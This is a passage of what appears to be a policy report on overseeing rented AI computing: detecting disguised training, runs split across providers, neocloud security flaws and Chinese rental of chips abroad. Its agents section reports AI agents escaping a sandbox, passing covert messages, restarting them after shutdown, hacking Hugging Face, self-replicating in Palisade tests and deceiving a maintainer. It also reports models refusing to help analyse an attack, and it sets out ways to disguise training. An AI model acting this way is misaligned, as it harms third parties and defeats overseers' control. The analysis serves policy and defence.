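| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, with one reading a second | 98.2% accuracy; 3.1% of other work wrongly classed as training |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings on one H200, with 10 million readings a second | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data-centre power, in five-minute traces | At least 96% of training runs detected, with 1% false alarms |
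| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings on one H200 | At least 99.9% of five-second training windows flagged; one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work |

Reading the built-in counters does not slow the GPU. But Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud tenant controls only its own programs and cannot alter the readings. A bare-metal tenant also controls the operating system and could send the provider false readings. An outside probe avoids this problem, and the provider could attach one without the tenant's help because it owns the equipment. However, a large cluster would need a great many probes.

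All four studies also tested training that someone had tried to hide. The counters detected only 43–87% of the hardest cases, in which the people hiding the training knew how an earlier version of the detector worked. With the current probe, Gargiulo and Kulp detected three of four disguises at least 99% of the time. The fourth disguise mixed small training updates into inference. They detected it 48–88% of the time, or at least 98% after adding a rule based on the dip during the update. The four disguises reduced training speed by 28–69%.

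Hiding training from the building's meter was also expensive. The most effective method that Kimpson and colleagues found hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the detector caught 87% of the runs over a full day. In a small experiment, that method needed 93% more computing to produce an equally good model. The same increase for a run of 10^26 FLOP would add about $180 million to a bill of $192 million. The experiment used a model with only 30 million weights, so the increase for a large model could be quite different.

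Kimpson's method would suit a system in which customers declare their work, because the detector needs no examples of forbidden training. It learns from recordings of the declared work and flags anything else. But it can miss training if the recordings themselves include some. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed one of the hidden runs entirely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. A provider would therefore have to know for certain what was running while it made the recordings.

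None of these results comes from a commercial cluster with thousands of GPUs. Both probe studies used a single H200 that plugs into an ordinary server slot. Gargiulo and Kulp tested models with 4 to 21 billion weights, and Kimpson's had only 168 million. The building simulation gives one job 90% of the peak AI power, but a neocloud may have dozens of tenants in one building and would need to meter each tenant's racks separately. The simulation's detector also looks for a regular rhythm, which some batch inference has too. The best evidence about larger jobs is from Rahman and Tajdari, who used servers with up to eight GPUs and detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread across several GPUs.

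Even an accurate detector can produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider handles 500 training jobs and 10,000 other jobs in a week, and the counters' error rates apply to whole jobs. The detector would correctly flag about 495 training jobs and wrongly flag 306 others, so 38% of its alarms would be false. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high if every alarm were reported to a regulator. A provider could reduce false alarms by examining only jobs that use thousands of GPUs. Most training is also legal, and power readings cannot show whether a model is for translation or for designing weapons.

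### One training run at five providers

Suppose a laboratory plans a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation. It divides the work evenly among five providers, which is lawful and may be the only way to find enough GPUs.

| | Each provider | All five |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 6,500 | 32,500 |
| GPU-hours | 14 million | 70 million |
| Cost at $2.74 per GPU-hour | $38 million | $192 million |
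| Computing at 40% utilisation | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Most the GPUs could have done at full speed | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP |

Each provider can estimate its own share from its bills. If it does not know the utilisation, it can calculate the most the GPUs could have done, which is still only half of 10^26. No provider has reason to think its customer has reached the threshold.

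California's SB 53 places transparency duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). If a laboratory slightly above that threshold reported its total training compute, none of the five providers could confirm an honest figure or contradict a false one.

Adding up the five records would give the total but would not prove a single run. A laboratory that trained five separate models with 2 × 10^25 FLOP each would leave the same GPU-hours and bills. To tell the difference, someone would have to compare the five clusters' network traffic and look for regular exchanges between them. Each provider would also have to recognise training on its own machines, as Rahman and Tajdari point out.

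The providers would first have to realise that they shared a customer, who might have signed through five subsidiaries. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) compares splitting purchases among providers to "structuring" in banking, where someone divides a large payment into small ones to avoid a report. It suggests that providers share information about customers who buy from several of them. But providers are competitors, so exchanging customer lists could breach confidentiality or competition law unless a trusted body handled the exchange.

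Heim and colleagues recommend that providers look at a customer's rate of use as well as the total, which a provider can do on its own. At 40% utilisation, 6,500 H100s would take about 15 months to reach 10^26 FLOP. A provider renting out that many chips on a long contract could therefore see that the customer might cross that threshold, and ask about its plans before it does.

### Why very large runs are harder to divide

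Heim and colleagues argue that a developer would struggle to stay below a threshold by dividing a run among providers. If the threshold is slightly above the largest existing models, and the next generation needs about ten times as much computing, the developer would need more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each. Few providers have big enough clusters, and it would be difficult to arrange so many contracts without attracting attention.

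The reply is convincing for runs far above the threshold. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days would need 325,000 H100s, or about 29,500 at each of eleven providers. Customers book clusters of that size long in advance, and each provider would know it had an exceptionally large customer.

It is much weaker near the threshold, where two providers are enough. The figure of 10^26 also dates from 2023. Chips have become faster since, and a fixed threshold becomes easier to avoid each year as clusters grow. On B200s, each of the five providers in the example would need to supply only about 2,900 GPUs for 90 days.

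Training across distant sites has weakened the reply further. Rahman describes methods in which each site trains its own copy of a model and only occasionally exchanges compressed corrections with the others. A large run therefore no longer has to be in one place, though it loses efficiency as the number of sites grows. The developer still needs at least as many GPU-hours, and usually more. A government can still expect a very large run to involve big, expensive contracts, but it can no longer expect to find them all at one provider or in one country.

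### Rented and privately owned chips

Despite these gaps, Heim and colleagues argue that cloud rental can make AI easier to oversee. Governments already rely on private companies to watch for violations in other industries. For example, banks check their customers and report suspicious payments, and airlines check passengers' identities. A cloud provider could similarly protect customers' models from theft, keep records of use, verify what customers report, and stop serving customers that break the rules.

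The argument is strongest when renting is compared with a developer owning its data centre. If a developer rents a cluster of 6,500 H100s, a separate company has the contract, the metered GPU-hours and the traffic logs, and can disconnect the machines. A developer that owns an identical cluster keeps the records and controls the machines itself. The chip seller, the power company and perhaps a lender know that the cluster exists and roughly how big it is, but little about how it is used. To find out, a government would have to rely on the developer's word, an employee who comes forward, or an inspection.

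A provider's reports about a customer are useful only if the provider is independent of that customer. Heim and colleagues warn that when a provider and a developer are the same company or close partners, both may benefit from a false report. For such cases, they suggest outside inspections and whistleblower protection. Financial dependence on a customer could have a similar effect. A neocloud that cuts off its largest customer may be unable to repay the loans it took out against that customer's contract, so it has a strong reason to accept a doubtful explanation.

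Ending service is also a crude measure when the customer is a reseller, because closing the reseller's account disconnects all its customers, including those who have done nothing wrong. The final user the provider wanted to stop may already have an account elsewhere. Strict checks could drive some customers to providers in countries with weaker rules and encourage the richest developers to buy their own chips.

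Rental also gives computing power to organisations that could not have bought the chips, either because they lack the money or because export controls forbid the sale. Without rental, these organisations might have no cluster at all, and the provider's records do little to make up for that added access if the provider never learns who the final user is. The case that rental helps oversight is therefore good for developers that could easily own their chips, but much weaker for these organisations.

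The difference between renting and owning could shrink if governments required independent power meters at privately owned data centres. The meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated is outside the operator's control and needs only two readings a second. It could alert an inspector to undeclared training, but the inspector would still need a legal or physical means of stopping it, whereas a cloud provider already has one.

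## Break-ins, fraud and AI agents that obtain computing power

Even if a provider checks its tenants carefully, someone else may be using its GPUs, either through a tenant's stolen account or by breaking into the provider's own systems. The unknown user might also be an AI agent, since AI agents broke into companies in 2026 without the agents' developers knowing.

| Route | Whom the provider's records show | Who bears the cost | What may give it away |
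|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen account | The real tenant | The tenant | Logins from new places, unusual use, a larger bill |
| Fraudulent sign-up | An invented customer, or someone whose details the fraudster stole | The provider, or the owner of a stolen card | A refused or disputed payment |
| Intrusion into the provider | Another tenant, or nobody | The provider and its tenants | Missing capacity, unexplained traffic or power use |

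An AI agent could use any of these routes. It acts without authority if neither its developer nor its user has allowed it to obtain computing power. An agent that rents a GPU with its user's card and permission is an ordinary customer, but the provider may be unable to distinguish it from an agent acting without authority.

### Stolen accounts and false customers

Programs usually log in to a cloud with an access key, a long string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who copies the key can act as the tenant. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists the hosting company Railway and the coding tool OpenCode among firms that had recently lost users' keys. Keys can evidently leak in bulk, though the list does not show that anyone used the leaked keys to run AI.

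Whether the tenant notices a theft depends partly on its contract. If a thief runs eight H100s for a week on an hourly account, the bill rises by about $4,700 at October's median advertised rate. On a reserved cluster, a thief who uses only idle GPUs adds nothing to the bill, so the tenant would have to spot the extra work in its own usage records.

Fraudulent sign-ups are easiest where a customer can open an account and start a machine within minutes. A fraudster with a stolen card may get a few hours of use before the card's owner complains. Large contracts are harder to obtain this way because they require paperwork and prepayment. A front company can supply both, and because it pays its bills, there is no failed payment to alert the provider.

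### What testers found at 25 providers

*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes the ClusterMAX team's in-depth tests of 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. The team looked for settings that providers had got wrong and for flaws that software makers had already disclosed, some of them more than three years earlier, rather than inventing new attacks.

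At one provider, the team could see 532 machines and other endpoints on the internal network, with names that revealed other customers. At another, where it had rented four servers, it could see 80. A third provider had given its monitoring dashboard a key that could read every tenant's logs and measurements. Those tenants included banks, telecoms companies and a national intelligence agency. The data showed project names and how busy each tenant's GPUs were (many were idle). It also showed the customers of resellers, so a provider can hold information about end users it has no contract with.

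The most serious case combined several weaknesses, including software more than two years out of date. One tenant could run programs on another tenant's machines, which the team demonstrated using its own two accounts. An intruder could have used the other tenant's GPUs, and the provider would have recorded the use under that tenant's name. A prominent inference company also used the same machines, so an attacker might have read its users' requests or changed the replies. If a user's coding agent runs any command it receives, a changed reply could spread the attack to the user's computer.

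The team also examined the data processing unit attached to each server, which can keep tenants apart only if the server cannot access the unit's controls. NVIDIA's default setting gives this access to the server's administrator, who in a bare-metal rental is the tenant. The team found at least one server where a tenant had this access. Wiping the server's drives does not remove changes to the unit, so one tenant's tampering could affect the next.

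These examples do not show what share of neoclouds has each fault, but the findings are specific. Within the team's 90-day limit, the providers either fixed the faults or confirmed in writing that they were fixing them. The 25 had agreed to let a rating team test their clusters, so providers that avoid such tests may well be worse.

These risks are one reason large AI laboratories rent bare metal and give the provider at most read-only access to their systems. Good security for the tenant can therefore make oversight harder, because the provider sees less.

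### What NVIDIA's security rules cover

Several of the faults concern matters that NVIDIA covers in its requirements for partners that want to rent capacity to it.

| What NVIDIA requires | What the ClusterMAX team found at one or more providers |
|---|---|
| No tenant can reach or observe another on any network | Tenants could see other customers' machines |
| The network for managing servers is closed to tenants | Some providers had left it open |
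| Separate control systems for tenants' Kubernetes clusters | Several tenants shared one |
| Firmware, the software built into devices, returns to a known good state between tenants | A tenant could reach the data processing unit, where changes can survive a wipe |

Nanos and colleagues do not name most of the providers, and not every provider rents to NVIDIA, so these faults do not necessarily break NVIDIA's rules.

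To guard against stolen accounts, NVIDIA requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, for every administrative login. Partners must let tenants set expiry dates for long-lived keys and must help them find unused accounts. Partners that offer Kubernetes must also join, or try to join, the group that privately handles its security faults, so they can fix faults before attackers read about them. These measures don't stop fraudulent sign-ups, because NVIDIA does not ask partners to verify new customers' identities.

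Nanos and colleagues recommend that neoclouds also join NVIDIA's scheme for early notice of faults. They know of only one neocloud, Together, that pays outside researchers for finding weaknesses. By November they had reported break-ins at companies in this business. Intruders had breached Lightning AI, which offers developers GPUs and tools, and the inference company Fireworks, where the breach affected Cursor, Notion and Uber. These incidents confirm that such companies are targets, but not that the intruders wanted their GPUs.

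### Agents that broke into other companies

The best-documented intrusion by AI agents began at OpenAI. In May 2026, OpenAI was training a model whose agents worked in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to Nanos and colleagues, agents broke into an internal server that supplied software packages, began leaving messages there for one another, and reached the internet on 26 May. OpenAI discovered this on 4 July, eight weeks after the first attack on the server, and closed it off. The agents had their message system running again four days later.

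On 9 July the agents began to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By 11 July they had administrator access to several groups of its servers. Hugging Face contained the attack on 13 July and published an account before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI detected its side of the intrusion on 19 July and announced two days later that its models had carried out the attack.

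OpenAI said the models were looking for the answers to a security test. They took control of another company's computers, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they used those computers to run copies of themselves. The intrusion was meant to steal data, so it should not be counted as a theft of computing power.

Even so, the incident shows that a customer check can do little in such a case. OpenAI rents nearly all its computing power, so the agents were presumably running on a provider's GPUs. That provider could have identified its customer correctly, measured every GPU-hour and recognised a training run, and still have had no reason to suspect an attack that OpenAI itself did not know about.

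*OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had also reached the internet from a supposedly secure environment and hacked into companies. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes full escape from breaking out of a developer's environment and breaking into someone else's. The last two have happened, but in October Sourbut still considered full escape hypothetical.

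Hugging Face had trouble defending itself because Anthropic's models refused to help analyse the attack, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Frustration over this led NVIDIA to launch the Open Secure AI Alliance in July, with more than 40 organisations that pledged to share security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the alliance mostly a lobbying effort.

### Tests of whether models can obtain computing power

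In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, created a benchmark called RepliBench to measure the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. These skills are obtaining resources, getting a model's weights, installing the model on new computers, and keeping it running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model in early results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

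That score counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model needs a success rate of only about 7% per attempt to have an even chance of passing. RepliBench also tests each skill separately, so a high score does not mean a model could perform them all in sequence.

Success in AISI's self-replication tests later rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found the gains only in controlled, simplified settings. AISI thought models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers. It had no evidence at that time of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

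In 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested AI models by telling each one to break into a server and install a working copy of an AI model on it. The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead.

| Model | Success when the model attempted the task | Success if a refusal counts as a failure |
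|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion weights | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion weights | 33% | 27% |

In a separate trial, the smaller Qwen model spread from one rented machine to three others in less than three hours, with no human help after the first instruction. The machines were in Canada, the United States, Finland and India.

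The targets were deliberately weak, each with one simple fault and no further defences. The rates are therefore weak evidence about well-run clouds, though they may be better evidence about badly run ones, given what the ClusterMAX team found. The Claude and GPT models tested are also no longer their developers' strongest.

A bigger gap in this evidence is that the models never had to open an account or find money, because Air and colleagues rented the machines themselves. Their result is evidence about taking computing power by breaking into machines, and does not show that a model could pay rent for months. A program that takes over GPUs may not need to pay for them. In the newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark describes a prototype computer virus, built by university and industry researchers, that runs its AI model on the GPUs of the machines it infects.

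### What holds such use back

The larger Qwen model needed two H100s in the Palisade test. Renting them at the advertised median of $3.53 per GPU per hour would cost about $170 a day, or $62,000 a year. A model with a trillion weights would probably need two eight-GPU servers, which would cost almost $500,000 a year at the same rate. One running copy can serve many agents at once, which lowers the cost per agent, but someone still has to rent or steal the capacity.

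Higher rents in 2026 have strengthened this limit, but better small models have weakened it. The Qwen model with 27 billion weights ran on a single A100, the predecessor of the H100, and succeeded as often as GPT-5.4 when both attempted the task.

Identity checks are probably getting weaker. AI models had growing success at passing them in AISI's controlled tests, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. In an AISI security exercise reported in August 2026, an agent built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to trick the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code, according to CybersecAsia's *As more AI agents go rogue* (2026). Deceiving a volunteer by message is easier than passing a bank's checks on a company, so the exercise is more worrying for quick online sign-ups than for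 large contracts.

The shortage of GPUs makes it hard for agents to rent more than a few. An agent that breaks in can get around the shortage by taking GPUs that other customers have already booked.

The developers of the strongest models keep the weights private, so a model such as Claude would also have to steal its own weights before it could run elsewhere. Open-weight models can be downloaded without theft, and in some of the Palisade runs the agent did this instead of copying the weights from the first machine.

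### Could agents take over a neocloud?

On 1 September 2026, two days after SemiAnalysis published its security findings, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever predicted that after the next escape, agents would "try taking over a neocloud to run more copies". In the post, which Nanos and colleagues reproduce, he urged neoclouds to greatly strengthen their security and urged companies with capable cybersecurity models to help them.

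Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in November that rogue agents could take over the internet, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports the contrary view of security experts who think familiar security measures and policies can largely control the danger.

The ClusterMAX findings partly support both sides. Fixes already existed for most of the faults, which suggests that ordinary security work would help a great deal. But many providers had not done that work, even though their customers include banks and AI laboratories. Sutskever's prediction also goes beyond the evidence on motive. The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face to complete a task, and the Palisade models copied themselves because the researchers told them to. An agent might still seek more GPUs to finish some other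 task.

An intruder that took over a neocloud with 10,000 H100s would have room for 5,000 copies of the larger Qwen model, or 625 copies of a model with a trillion weights. Tenants would probably notice if their jobs stopped, so the intruder would do better to use idle GPUs. If it controlled the provider's management software, it might also be able to falsify the inventory and block commands to shut servers down. Staff could still cut the power to the building, but copies that had already spread to other providers would keep running.

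## How Chinese companies use rented chips abroad

Despite US export controls, Chinese companies can use advanced American AI chips by renting them in other countries. These rentals were generally lawful until a US rule of November 2026 required licences for large ones. They are the best-documented case of companies using computing power they are not allowed to buy. Reporters and officials have named several tenants, but have rarely established how many GPUs a tenant used or which models it trained on them.

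### Training abroad and serving at home

People who work in Chinese data centres have a phrase for the usual arrangement, "train abroad, infer at home", according to Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a Chinese business magazine's report from August 2026. It typically works like this:

1. A company outside China buys the GPUs and installs them in a data centre in a third country, such as Malaysia. The chips never enter China.
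2. A Chinese developer rents the cluster, either directly or through a subsidiary or reseller.
3. The developer sends its training data to the cluster. Its engineers log in from China and run the training over the network.
4. The engineers copy the finished weights back to China and install the model on GPUs there.

The last step, copying the model from the provider's servers, is quick. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that became central to this dispute, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, that is 2.8 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in less than 40 minutes. Once the developer has a copy, the provider cannot get the model back by ending the rental.

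Chinese companies train models abroad because training needs large clusters of the fastest chips, while inference can run on fewer, slower ones. Caijing reports that China has plenty of low-end and mid-range computing power but lacks enough of the high-end power that very large models need. On average, Chinese facilities had filled only 71% of their racks by the end of June. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that two leading Chinese chips, Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590, perform 55% to 75% below an H100. A developer using them instead of H100s would need to connect two to four times as many chips.

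### Moonshot and the GB300s in Thailand

Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and said that it performed almost as well as Anthropic's Fable. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of using restricted chips. He wrote on X that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House*).

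US guidance from May 2026 confirmed that anyone selling advanced chips to a company headquartered in China needs a licence, even if the chips go to a subsidiary in another country. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that this requirement dates from 2023. If Moonshot owned the servers in Thailand, someone probably broke the export rules, but if it rented them from another company, perhaps nobody did. Kratsios's wording could describe owning, renting or some of both.

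His "likely" also suggests that officials inferred the training from other evidence. Chiacu's Reuters report on the post doesn't give the number of GPUs, name the owner of the Thai data centre or describe the evidence. Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters. The US government may have good intelligence that it doesn't want to reveal, but outsiders cannot tell whether most of the work on K3 ran on the Thai cluster or only a few experiments did.

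Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on another model's output, in this case Fable's. China's Ministry of Commerce flatly rejected that charge, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by the US research centre CSET. The denial concerns distillation, so it doesn't settle anything about the chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist, Thairath Online reported, but he tied possible sanctions to proof of intellectual property violations.

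About two weeks later, on 7 August, foreign media reported that BIS, the agency that administers US export controls, had begun an inquiry into how Chinese AI companies obtain NVIDIA chips and computing power through third parties abroad. Caijing says this was the first time BIS had made remote rental a priority alongside smuggling, and that many people think Kratsios's accusation prompted the inquiry.

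### ByteDance in Malaysia

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is probably the most important Chinese tenant in Southeast Asia. Most of the evidence comes from the companies and banks that finance its data centres. In November 2026, bankers stopped work on a proposed $480 million loan to buy NVIDIA chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, according to *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). At $45,000 for an H100 and its share of a server and network, the loan would have paid for more than 10,000 GPUs, though newer chips would cost more.

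Garcia Herrero found ties to China on a much larger scale. Two operators, Bridge and DayOne, hold 35% of the capacity of the region's ten largest data-centre companies, and their ties to China are mainly through ByteDance. ByteDance has also arranged a loan of almost $30 billion, reportedly to finance data centres in the region. Fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion of it, or 64%.

All this is good evidence that ByteDance uses a great deal of computing capacity outside China, but weaker evidence that it trains models there for use at home. TikTok has hundreds of millions of users outside China, so ByteDance would need foreign data centres even without US chip restrictions. A loan document can identify the tenant and the hardware without showing whether the tenant uses the hardware to serve TikTok's users or to train models for use in China.

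### Tencent and Datasection in Japan

The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, was using a large part of about 15,000 Blackwell GPUs belonging to Datasection, a Japanese company, under a contract that went through a third party. If so, someone checking Datasection's customer records might find the third party before Tencent.

Tencent told Reuters that its purchases and leases of computing power comply with the law, including export controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). Its president, Martin Lau, then told investors on 18 November that the new US rule would leave Chinese companies with less advanced computing power. Lau had little reason to exaggerate such a problem to shareholders, so his warning is strong evidence that foreign capacity matters to Tencent,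 but it does not confirm the details of the contract in Japan. Garcia Herrero writes that deals in Japan are already under review after the rule, but does not name the companies.

### Megaspeed in Singapore

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is a harder case because people suspect it of both helping Chinese customers use restricted chips and sending chips to China. It could have helped those customers by renting out the chips, but sending them to China would be smuggling. Megaspeed has denied diverting chips illegally.

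Singapore filings show that Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary, provided financing to Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Large tenants often help pay for a provider's chips, but the filings do not establish that Alibaba used any GPUs in return. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

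It is unclear whether Megaspeed was ever an NVIDIA Cloud Partner. Reuters calls it a cloud-computing company but does not mention membership, and even very large purchases of NVIDIA's chips would not prove that it was a partner. Membership would raise doubts about how NVIDIA chooses its partners, but it would be weak evidence that Megaspeed knew its customers.

Megaspeed says that reports about its business lack verifiable evidence and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate them.

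The Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access on 16 November, five days after the resignation (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The scandal may have sped up the rule, but officials were already working on the problem. The House of Representatives had passed a bill on remote access in January, and the BIS inquiry was three months old. The rule stayed in force after NVIDIA's board reinstated Huang on 23 November.

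### Other ways to get the same chips

Rental is easy to confuse with two other routes, partly because the same countries and sometimes the same companies appear in all three.

| Route | Where the GPUs are | Who controls the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Rental abroad | A third country | The provider |
| Purchase by a foreign subsidiary | A third country | The Chinese company |
| Smuggling | China | Whoever receives the chips |

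A separate company can switch off the machines only if the Chinese company rents them, rather than buying them through a foreign subsidiary. These purchases may have been substantial. A source in the chip supply chain told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips went to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries in about a year, while sellers were unsure whether they needed a licence.

Smuggling also seems to happen on a very large scale. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips that ended up in China. That is enough power for 1.2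 million H100s, if each H100 and its share of a server draw 1.25 kilowatts.

Smuggled chips can also end up on the rental market inside China. Moonshot signed a deal in August 2026 to rent 32 servers with B300 chips in the western Chinese city of Qingyang, according to financing documents that Bloomberg obtained (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). The owner, Lingmeixin, is described on its website as a drone distributor. It had bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, and the documents do not show how that company got them. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any business relationship with Lingmeixin. Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had a US export licence.

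According to the documents, the rent was $64.8 million, or about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg estimates is roughly 350% above the US rate. If the figures are right, a Chinese developer that cannot rent abroad may have to pay about four and a half times as much at home. Loan records can reveal a tenant's name. Lingmeixin had borrowed $30 million and pledged both the servers and the Moonshot contract as security, so Moonshot's name appeared in the lender's paperwork. After Bloomberg asked about the records, they no longer mentioned Moonshot.

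### How much computing power China rents

Nobody publishes a count of the GPUs that Chinese companies rent. The most detailed estimate was released in October 2026, before the new rule, by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. It adds up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud capacity, all measured in H100 equivalents. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary, gives the totals. Subtracting the rented capacity leaves the chips that are inside China or otherwise in Chinese possession.

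| Millions of H100 equivalents | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Everything else | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Total | 4.6 | 8.8 |
| Share rented abroad, as the institute reports it | 23% | 32% |

The 2026 figures give 22%, probably because they are rounded. Rental would provide 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100 equivalents that the institute expected China to gain in a year. Without any foreign rental in 2027, China would have 6.0 million, about 30% more than its 2026 total including rentals, instead of 91% more. So the forecast implies that cutting off rental entirely would greatly slow the growth of China's computing power but not stop it.

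The institute also expected US-designed chips to provide about 65% of the 2027 total, or 5.7 million H100 equivalents. If all the rented chips are US-designed, roughly half of China's access to US chips would come through rental.

These shares may understate how much Chinese companies rely on rented chips for training. If China uses half of its 4.6 million H100 equivalents for training, including all the capacity it rents abroad, rented chips do 43% of the training despite being less than a quarter of the total. Nobody has measured how much of the total or of the rented capacity goes to training, but if companies do train abroad and run inference at home, rented chips' share of training is larger than their share of the total.

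Other estimates are less precise. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres now provide about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies, somewhat above the institute's figure for 2026. In May, King (2026) called the amount unknown in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, but calculated that renting even a modest share of US cloud computing could increase China's total by more than 60%. King was illustrating how much Chinese companies could rent, while the institute tried to estimate how much they do rent. The institute's estimate of one million H100 equivalents would add 28% to the 3.6 million that China has by other means.

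### How much of Southeast Asia's capacity is Chinese

Garcia Herrero's main estimate is that 32% of live data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China, based on the owners and tenants she can identify. The Institute for Progress's 32% for 2027 is a share of China's computing power, so the match is a coincidence.

Her upper bound is 63%, which assumes that every tenant she could not identify is Chinese. If both figures describe the same buildings, the tenants of about 31% of the region's capacity are unknown, almost as much as she can link to China. If Chinese tenants rented half of that capacity, the true share would be around 47%.

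The unknown share is so large partly because most data centres in Southeast Asia are colocation sites, where companies put their own servers in a landlord's building. Garcia Herrero reports that companies built only 16% of the region's data centres for their own use, compared with 48% of live capacity in the United States. Colocation leases are usually private, and even a researcher who learns a tenant's name may not know who uses the GPUs.

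For the same reason, Chinese use could exceed even 63%. The estimate classifies known tenants as Chinese or non-Chinese based on what outsiders know about them, so a Singaporean cloud company could count as non-Chinese while renting most of its GPUs to a developer in Beijing. The estimate can also overstate Chinese use of AI chips, because a building with a Chinese owner may have American tenants, and data-centre capacity normally includes ordinary servers not used for AI. The two percentages are useful for judging the region's financial exposure to China, but nobody can convert them into a number of GPUs.

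A rough check suggests that the two estimates are compatible. Garcia Herrero says that about two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand is in Southeast Asia. Two-thirds of the Institute for Progress's figure would be about 670,000 H100 equivalents, which would draw about 830 megawatts if they were all H100s, and less if many were Blackwells. Data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor alone had contracts for more than 2,300 megawatts, up from under 400 at the end of 2023, according to a Structure Research report cited by Caijing. Not all of that capacity is running yet, but the institute's estimate would fit comfortably in the region.

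### The rush before the rule

In early November Chinese companies began trying to reserve more NVIDIA capacity abroad because they expected the scandal around Huang to bring tighter restrictions. Three unnamed people told Reuters that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving capacity and that other companies had contacted data-centre operators. Smaller AI laboratories were considering approaching large providers in Southeast Asia. Traders also began to stockpile restricted chips in China's grey market.

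Reuters did not report that any of these companies had signed a contract. Signing one would have been difficult because so few GPUs were free anywhere. The rule took effect on 19 November, a week after the report, and also covers existing customers. Lau said it would affect everyone "no matter when you actually started leasing" (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). A company that reserved early may have gained a few months of use at most, unless its provider gets a licence.

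### What Chinese developers expect to lose

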